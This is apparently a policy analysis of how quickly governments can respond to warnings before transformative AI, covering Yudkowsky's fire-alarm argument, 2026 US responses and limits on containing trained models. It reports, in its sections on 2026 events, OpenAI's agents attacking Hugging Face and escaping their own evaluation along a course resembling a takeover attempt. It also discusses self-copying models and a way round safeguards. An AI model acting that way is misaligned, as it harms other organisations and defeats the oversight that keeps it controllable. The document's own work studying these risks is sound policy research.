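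If each student in a group had responded independently at the 75% rate, someone would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky attributes this to people checking how others are reacting while trying to look calm themselves, so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

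His argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. **People who put off work on AI safety are waiting for a sign.** They say that artificial general intelligence is too far away for useful work, which implies that some later event will tell them when to start. Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if people knew that aliens would land in 30 years, they would start thinking about it today.
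2. **Breakthroughs can look distant even to the people about to make them.** Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.
3. **Everyone else knows less.** The date of a breakthrough depends on the people with the best ideas, so an average researcher's sense of difficulty says little about it.
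4. **Tools improve.** Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do what is still hard.
5. **Confident forecasts have no model behind them.** Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat that they were sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.
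6. **People can explain away any sign.** When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could play chess without general intelligence.
7. **So no event short of a working system will convince everyone.** People who wait for one will act too late.

The historical examples are a selection, and Yudkowsky does not count how often insiders judged the date correctly. He has better evidence for the fifth point. In a 2017 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Other researchers, asked about all tasks instead of all occupations, gave the same chance within 44 years. The gap persisted in a later survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, where the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The second date also depends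 on businesses adopting the machines.

Points 2 to 5 are about predicting a system that does not exist yet. A government that waits for near-transformative AI has an easier task, because evaluators can test the system directly. The sixth point still applies, because the government also has to judge what will come next. It could accept that AI writes most of a company's code and still believe that coding was easier than it looked, as critics of Deep Blue believed about chess.

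Yudkowsky expected that even after many alarming results, cautious people would say only that such AI was perhaps 10 or 15 years away. By 2026, prominent researchers were publicly discussing two or three years, so the fear of looking foolish has held people back less than he predicted. He was right that disagreement would continue. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was near. AI achieved them, but there was still no general agreement that it was near. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm only if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean.

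### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) thinks that a fire alarm is the wrong comparison for Yudkowsky to use. Fire alarms get people to leave partly by creating common knowledge, but they can also provide evidence or an authority to obey, and most of these effects can build up gradually. For example, a survey of researchers or a public warning from a respected scientist can each make concern about AI a little more acceptable. Governments and scientists also took precautions over the ozone layer, climate change and genetic engineering without anything like a fire alarm.

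A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that Yudkowsky could accept all of this. Most risks may well lack a fire alarm, the commenter argued, but that is bad news. Common knowledge takes work to create and will not appear unless somebody does that work, just as a building has an alarm because someone installed one before the fire.

Grace's examples show that agreement can grow without an alarm, but not that it grows quickly. Scientists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible, until 1987. If concern about AI grew as slowly, it would have to begin long before a two-year interval. It has already begun, which supports Grace's argument, but agreement could still come too late.

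Yudkowsky also doubted that a clear sign would help much. He argued that an institution that has mishandled a problem in many ways at once will probably mishandle the next warning too, because it lacks the habits needed to respond well. He suggested a test for people who think that a 50% chance of human-level AI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else also believed the estimate and approved of acting on it. If acting would then feel easier, their hesitation came from fear of embarrassment rather than doubt about the evidence.

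### Questions that evidence may answer too late

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects several basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he thinks people have to act, and pause development, without settling them. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, an estimate that reflects these disputes and that he does not claim is precise.

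People disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Reed's summary of an interview with Irving describes two to three years as a real possibility, though Irving accepts that it could take 10 to 20. The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will remain much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. Developers may find out only by building systems that can do the fuzzy tasks.

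Another question is whether companies can keep such systems under control. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says that companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. All the evidence so far comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. The plans can only be tested directly on a superhuman system, and by then a failed plan might be impossible to correct.

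Irving's argument is strongest for questions of this second kind and applies much less to whether near-transformative AI exists. Before anyone builds a superhuman system, evaluators can check whether AI completes a project lasting several weeks, and a company can estimate how much of its research AI does. A government could therefore establish that the interval had begun while experts still disagreed about how it would end. If it waited for them to settle whether superhuman AI could be kept safe, the interval might be over before it acted.

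Public arguments in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about what current abilities imply. Christiano once expected a takeoff that would give governments several years of visible change, but now expects much faster gains within a year or two. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt. The agents differed mainly in that they did not treat people as obstacles or seek full control. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the AI industry has imposed.

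The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will eventually pass human intelligence. Another test score is unlikely to settle this, because both men could accept the score and still disagree about later models. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that specialists with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

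### When officials accept it

Officials usually get their information from experts, and that information can take time to reach them. Freedom Bunker reports that Geoffrey Hinton used to warn that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. After attending Christiano's lectures in November 2026, he was alarmed to hear that it might happen in 18 months, and he planned to tell the European Union's 27 leaders so in Dublin on 13 November. The summit, the leaders' first devoted to AI, came 120 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If Christiano's 18 months had started on the day of the disclosure, more than a fifth of that time would have passed by the summit.

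Officials may not accept what they hear in a briefing. The leaders came mainly to discuss how Europe could catch up with the United States and China, and a dispute about peace talks over Ukraine threatened to take up the day. They could also find a prominent expert who disagreed. In September, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had dismissed a 10% risk figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science".

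Officials who follow AI through the news may also miss how fast it is moving. *Warning shots*, a 2026 forum post, compares them to spectators beside a racetrack. A car at 150 mph and a car at 400 mph both go past in a flash, though an engineer would know the second was extraordinary. Major improvements now arrive with each new model, so people who read only the headlines may just see steady progress. The comparison is only an impression, but it suggests that officials might not notice a faster takeoff any more easily than a slower one.

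Officials can act before experts agree. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious threats while still arguing about how likely they are. A government that treated near-transformative AI this way could decide in advance which observations would be enough for it to act, and so avoid what may be the longest of the four delays. It would still depend on companies to measure and report their systems' abilities.

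## How quickly governments can act after a warning

Officials who accept that near-transformative AI exists still have to agree on what to do about it. Two departments can want different responses to the same test results if one sees a threat to banks' computers and the other sees a lead over China. Officials then need legal authority, which they may have to ask a legislature for. They also need staff who understand the systems, tests to run and a secure place to run them. Finally, they need a way to make companies or other governments comply. A response's lead time covers all four stages, though a government can announce a policy after completing only the first.

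Some responses are faster because other people do part of the work or have already done it. An export-control letter relies on a law that Congress passed years ago, and the company that receives it does most of the work of complying. A treaty takes longer because governments that may distrust each other have to agree on it, each country has to ratify it, and it often requires inspectors.

| Instrument | Example | Starting point | Time to adoption | Time to effect |
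|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency letter | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Launch of the models, June 2026 | Days | Days |
| Export rule | US limits on AI chips in overseas data centres | Announcement, 16 November 2026 | None | 3 days |
| Executive order | US voluntary testing of AI models | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1–2 months | 3–4 months (deadline for the testing framework) |
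| Voluntary accord | White House accord | Hugging Face attack, 11 July 2026 | 80 days | 204 days (target for board reviews) |
| State statute | California's frontier AI law | Bill, January 2025 | 9 months | 12 months |
| State statute | New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | 9 months | 22 months |
| EU regulation | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | 37 months | 63 months (enforcement powers) |
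| Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | 28 months | 43 months |
| Treaty | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 23 years | 25 years |
| Treaty with inspections | US–Soviet missile treaty (INF) | Start of talks, November 1981 | 6 years | 6 years 7 months |
| Treaty with inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | 13 years | 17 years |

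The rows are only roughly comparable because they start from different points. Some start from a warning and include the time governments took to decide. Others start from a bill or an announcement and leave that time out, which makes the chip rule and the state laws look faster than they were.

Even so, the differences are large enough to matter if the interval is about two years. In the earlier illustration, recognition took 16 of the 24 months, leaving governments eight. The letter, the order and the accord could be completed in eight months, but neither state law could. If recognition were immediate, both state laws could be completed in time, New York's with two months to spare. The AI Act and the treaties would still take too long.

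Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue on 3 October 2008, 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But Treasury staff had outlined a plan that April, and the law mainly gave money to a department that already existed. A law that needs a new inspectorate cannot take effect as fast, even if legislators pass it just as quickly.

### The European Union's AI Act

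The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act 14 months later.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
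| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | First postponed duties for high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Remaining postponed duties for high-risk systems apply | 87 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no rules written for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release midway through the legislative process served as a warning, and legislators responded fairly quickly because they could add rules to a bill already under negotiation. They agreed on rules for such models about a year after the release, although France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation instead. The Commission then had to wait almost 32 months for its enforcement powers, which came about 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Companies whose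 models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The long wait fits what European specialists expected. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 specialists in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. The panel agreed that whether AI rules stay useful depends more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on the rules' technical details or scope. Only two of the 22 people who answered the first round worked in industry, so the survey is limited evidence of companies' views.

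The EU changed the AI Act in eight months, though the Centre for Future Generations had expected it to be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Bringing the original Act into force had taken 39 months. Companies had good reason to welcome the postponement, so its speed does not show that the EU could tighten its rules as quickly.

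The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the time of the attack, more than five years after the Act was proposed, the EU could not yet penalise a breach of its rules for these models. The Act also excludes most systems that a company uses only internally.

### State laws in the United States

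California took two attempts to pass an AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed its successor a year later, so almost 23 months passed between the first bill's introduction and a law taking effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. The governor then negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and companies got another year to prepare. Of the 22 months between the bill's introduction and the law taking effect, more than 18 came after the legislature voted.

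States kept legislating in 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions safety audits in Illinois and new Californian laws, signed in October, that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Validation matters because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody can tell which auditors are competent. Congress is also considering a FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

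State laws can apply to most leading American developers because those companies do business in California and New York. But a state cannot negotiate with China, and President Trump has tried to discourage states from passing AI rules he opposes.

### Building international verification

Governments that limit their own AI development want to know that others are doing the same. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what runs inside them. From outside, a company training a harmless language model looks much like one developing a system with military uses.

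Arms control gives some idea of how long it takes to set up inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF treaty, which eliminated their medium-range ground-launched missiles, in December 1987, and inspectors started work seven months later. The inspectors had a list of sites to visit and two countries' missiles to count. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force, while a preparatory commission recruited and trained inspectors. Inspecting AI looks more like the chemical case, because most of the facilities are civilian and their owners have trade secrets to protect.

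If verification depends on new features in AI chips, it can expand only as fast as manufacturers produce those chips. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers need two years to design and test the feature, and that the world's AI computing capacity then triples every year. Older chips would still make up a third of capacity one year after the new chips went on sale, and a ninth after two years. Covering about 90% of capacity would therefore take four years from the start of design, twice the central estimate for the interval. Even then, the older chips would have as much computing capacity as the whole world had when the new chips went on sale, enough to run a large hidden project.

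Inspectors could start sooner if they attached monitoring equipment to existing data centres, but governments and companies would have to let them in. These figures leave out the time governments need to agree on limits worth verifying.

### Why the ozone response was faster than nuclear control

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first ozone warning, but they moved much faster toward the end of that period. In May 1985, researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Governments signed the Protocol 28 months later.

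Diplomats had already done much of the work when the paper came out. Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on chemicals but created a procedure for adding them. A few companies made most of the CFCs responsible, and the largest, DuPont, thought it could develop substitutes. The Protocol also started modestly, requiring members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 members agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

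Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had shown conclusively that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They acted on the alarming discovery of the hole and a theory that scientists had discussed for over a decade. This is a precedent for acting on AI before experts agree.

Nuclear weapons came with a much clearer warning. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and within six months the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to create an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and objected to the proposed inspections. By the end of the year, the talks were effectively deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its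 own bomb in 1949, and governments did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968.

Yet the American government acted quickly at home. Less than a year after Hiroshima, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which placed nuclear technology under a civilian commission. International limits took much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the bomb was dangerous, but neither would risk disarming or opening its facilities first.

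The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Eight months after the crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline. In August 1963 they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after talks that had begun in 1958. The ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspectors on site.

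Few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, just as few could make CFCs, and an industry with few companies is easier to regulate. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and DuPont could sell a substitute. A government that gives up more capable AI has no substitute and, as with nuclear weapons, might fall behind a rival. The nuclear case is therefore the better guide to international limits on AI. It suggests that governments may need months to set up a hotline and years to agree on limits.

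### From Mythos Preview to the export controls

In 2026, the US government received one warning from a demonstration and another from an incident. In April, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Officials took the April warning seriously. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that policymakers and federal security officials cited the model as evidence that the hacking threat was changing fast. Trump had previously favoured leaving the industry alone, and Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) describes the resulting order as a shift in his strategy.

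Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a nearly identical order 12 days later, on 2 June. The dispute may also have shortened the time the government gets with a new model before wider release. Earlier drafts had reportedly given it 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), and the final version allows up to 30.

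The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of federal computers and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for sharing models. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval. The order does not call for testing how much AI research a model can do, although that ability most directly affects how long governments would have to respond before transformative AI.

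Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took much more forceful action when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic launched them (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

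The controls required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. S&P Global (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Neither side explained what technical changes had been made to get them lifted.

The department could act so fast because it skipped most of the usual steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no interagency review, so the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to sign off. Members of Congress criticised the department for using private letters instead of rules that apply to every company. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted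 a transparent process set out in law.

A fast response in one case is also weak evidence of broader capacity. According to S&P Global, Kessler's bureau had not blacklisted anyone new for about nine months, its longest pause since 2008, and it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. When asked whether the government could compel the next company to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew what tools the bureau had. OpenAI had already agreed to a White House request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

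### From the Hugging Face attack to December

Neither measure was designed for what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The voluntary testing scheme was not due until 1 August, and it gives the government access to models before companies release them to others. Export controls limit who may use a model, but they don't contain agents that break out of their developer's own tests.

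On 29 September, 80 days after the attack began, Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring, the companies promised:

- internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
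- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- an independent external auditor to assess the same controls
- an independent board committee to oversee the work and receive the reports

The accord leaves open whether these promises should become law "over time". The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump refused to slow development the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

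President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023, the first set eight months after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 accord came sooner after its trigger, but after three more years of progress in AI, the federal government was still using voluntary commitments.

Governments may take some binding measures under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into leading AI companies and can compel testimony and documents. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which first met at the end of the month. It is considering how liability law applies to AI, and its report is due 120 days after the announcement, around 1 February 2027.

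On 3 December, officials and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. If they meet those deadlines, the first board reviews will come almost seven months after the attack. The government has not said what happens to a company that misses them.

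### The US–China dialogue

The two governments moved on a similar schedule. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

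A channel between the US and China could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, because the first country's government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. Its usefulness depends on details that were still unsettled two months later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026) quotes an investor who asked how the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

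Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on minimum safety rules, but this is unconfirmed.

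A government can act much faster alone, as the United States did the same week. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect three days later, on the day of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026). The full lead time was longer, since Bessent had complained the week before about delays at the department. But the rule was binding from the start, while the incident channel depended on two governments that were also restricting each other's technology.

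### What the 2026 responses show about warnings

On an optimistic reading, warnings changed policy within weeks. A president who had wanted a hands-off approach ordered government testing of AI within two months of Mythos Preview. His officials took two commercial models offline within days of launch. Eleven weeks after the July attack, six companies had accepted outside auditors, and the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI incidents.

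On the pessimistic reading, governments mostly obtained promises. The June order is voluntary and rules out licensing. The export controls lasted 18 days and ended without a public standard for the next model. The accord relies on companies to choose their own auditors and check themselves. The incident channel had no public definition of an incident.

Both readings rely on the same events, so the disagreement is about what counts as acting. In terms of the four stages, the US government agreed fairly quickly that hacking by AI was a problem, relied on authority it already had, and had begun to build capacity. It had little new enforcement power, and by December no federal law required a company to submit its most capable model for testing.

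The lack of a law is weak evidence by itself, because only 145 days passed between the start of the attack and the meeting of 3 December, and California needed a year to bring its law into force. Kessler has said he expects more rules on the release of advanced models. But the short time doesn't fully explain the lack of a law, since the administration's June order rejected mandatory licensing and the vice president presented cooperation with companies as the better policy.

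The pessimistic reading is therefore closer to the truth about waiting for near-transformative AI before regulating it. But the voluntary measures still have some force. Companies have seen that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within days, which gives them a reason to cooperate with the testing scheme. The strength of that threat depends on whether officials are willing to use it against companies they also consider essential to competing with China.

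### Warnings that governments ignore, misread or use to justify racing

Many hopes for a slower takeoff rest on warning shots, and the responses of 2026 illustrate three ways in which they can fail.

Governments can ignore a warning, especially one that causes little harm. The events of 2026 count partly against Yudkowsky's view that institutions will mishandle one warning after another, because officials responded to a model that had injured nobody. But after a series of small incidents, people can also come to see them as normal and mostly harmless.

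A government may also respond to the wrong problem. After Mythos Preview showed that AI could find and exploit software flaws, the White House ordered better defences and tests of hacking ability. Those were sensible responses, but they would not help a government find out that AI was doing half of a company's research. A more accurate lesson might have been that an AI system's abilities in any field can advance faster than the government's ability to test them.

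A warning fails most seriously when it speeds up the race. A government that sees how powerful AI has become may conclude that it must not let a rival have it first. In September 1949, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb 130 days after announcing the test, though the United States could have treated the test as a reason to revive international control. In 2026, Trump postponed the May order because he feared losing ground to China, and the version he signed promised to protect America's "global AI dominance".

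People who expect warning shots to help can reply that a shock makes governments more willing to act, but that they usually adopt a plan someone has already prepared. No treaty was ready as an alternative to the hydrogen bomb, whereas the ozone paper appeared two months after the Vienna Convention. The argument is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it, and the Baruch Plan failed despite detailed preparation.

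The Centre for Future Generations thinks that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act together. The Hugging Face attack led to a one-page accord and talks about a hotline, so a treaty would presumably take something much worse. As AI becomes more capable, an incident that serious is more likely to do irreversible damage, or to come too late for some of the responses governments would have chosen.

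## Which options close before transformative AI arrives

A response stops working once the conditions it depends on are gone. Governments can enforce a ban on large training runs only while dangerous AI requires a large data centre. They can control AI through a few companies only while those companies alone have the best systems. Either condition could end years before transformative AI arrives, and one could end before the other. Kokotajlo claims that people could lose control before growth speeds up. In that extreme case, nearly every option would close early. Other responses, such as paying benefits to redundant workers, remain possible after transformative AI arrives if the government is still in charge.

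### What governments would need in order to stop AI development

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, should they later decide to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He assumes a regime in which governments:

- prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computation
- move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check that nobody uses them for prohibited training
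- track new chips from the factory
- restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on more efficient training
- let other governments verify all of this.

People could keep using existing AI systems, because Barnett does not class them as "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly to include AI that could cause a catastrophe, AI that could substantially help to build such a system, and AI that someone could modify to do either.

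Near-transformative AI that does a large share of AI research might therefore qualify. If it does, the option of preventing its training closes on the day the interval begins, however long the interval lasts. By the time officials recognise the system, they can only contain it and stop its successors from being trained.

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

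| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Someone gets round the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training, or gain ability by running for longer | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
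| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive and copy itself unaided | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement are not credible |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they mostly follow from the fact that nobody can take back knowledge or software once it has spread, while leaders can change their minds. Reversible losses can still be dangerous. In Barnett's map of causes, eight of the other 14 losses, including refusing inspections, can lead directly to someone developing a dangerous model. A state that refuses inspections this year could accept them next year, but that would help little if a rival had trained a dangerous model in the meantime.

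Barnett says that governments would need much the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it, if they wanted to be sure that everyone complied. Governments that accepted less assurance could use liability law or company safety reports without most of that monitoring, so these weaker responses stay available for longer.

### From better algorithms to an unenforceable ban

Better algorithms could make the ban unenforceable even if governments never lost track of a chip:

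1. Researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.
2. Governments have to lower the legal limit to keep it below what a dangerous model needs.
3. Smaller clusters become sufficient to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to find and monitor those too, and there are many more of them.
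4. Eventually a single consumer graphics chip might be enough, and no government could inspect every computer that contained one.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors monitor every cluster of more than 100. The ban starts to fail when the computation needed has fallen a thousandfold, because 100 chips are then enough.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 100 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
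|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10x | 3 | 5 |
| 60x | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The dates could be earlier. A secret project that trained for a year, where an ordinary developer would take three months, would need a quarter as many chips. At tenfold progress a year, the ban would then start to fail about seven months sooner. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might hide that traffic.

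They could also be much later. Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency gains of only 1.5x a year for small-scale training. If training on clusters of 100 chips improved at that rate, the thousandfold fall would take 17 years. The starting point is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs today.

The regime would slow the first step by restricting research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could regularly interview researchers about their work. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. These methods stop working once AI can do the research itself, so this option probably closes during the interval.

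### Why a trained model is hard to contain

Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. If eight chips can run a model, the 100,000 chips that trained it could run 12,500 copies at once. To prevent training, inspectors have to find a large building that uses a great deal of electricity, but to prevent use they have to find every small cluster that might hold a copy.

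Models are easy to copy too. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under 15 minutes. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because they spread the work across chips and save the model at intervals.

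A government might delete every copy of a model's weights and still be unable to prove it. Inspectors from a rival country can confirm that a data centre has no power, but they cannot rule out that someone kept a drive with the weights on it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and points out that a developer could keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one.

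Containment gets harder in stages. While only the developer has the model, a government can monitor that company and its computers. After a leak or a public release, it would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model. If the model can also obtain computers and copy itself without help, only desperate measures remain. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even these might not work.

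A government can withdraw a model from customers much more easily than it can prove to a rival that the model no longer exists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken out of use within days, but Anthropic kept the weights, and the department did not have to convince China that no copies remained.

### Decisions that people cannot leave to later AI

Other options close for political reasons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people should focus on making superintelligent AI safe and leave every other problem for it to solve. They agree that some problems can be left to it. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand today will bring little benefit after that happens. They also expect nanotechnology to come late enough that most preparation can wait, although they want a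 few people to develop expertise in it now.

Waiting for more capable AI to solve a problem fails if the problem arrives first. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government or an AI company. Others could not then rely on a later, more capable system to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

Waiting also fails if the solution has to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why it might:

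Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and these precedents could affect how many armed drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based mainly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that a new one would survive rapid technological change, because few countries could do much in space for most of that time.

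Replacing political leaders and chief executives takes time, so the people in charge when near-transformative AI arrives may still be in charge when transformative AI does. If a country elects its leader every four years and the two arrivals are two years apart, the chance of an election in between is 50%. Leaders also need time to learn about AI, and may not keep up if they start only after near-transformative AI arrives.

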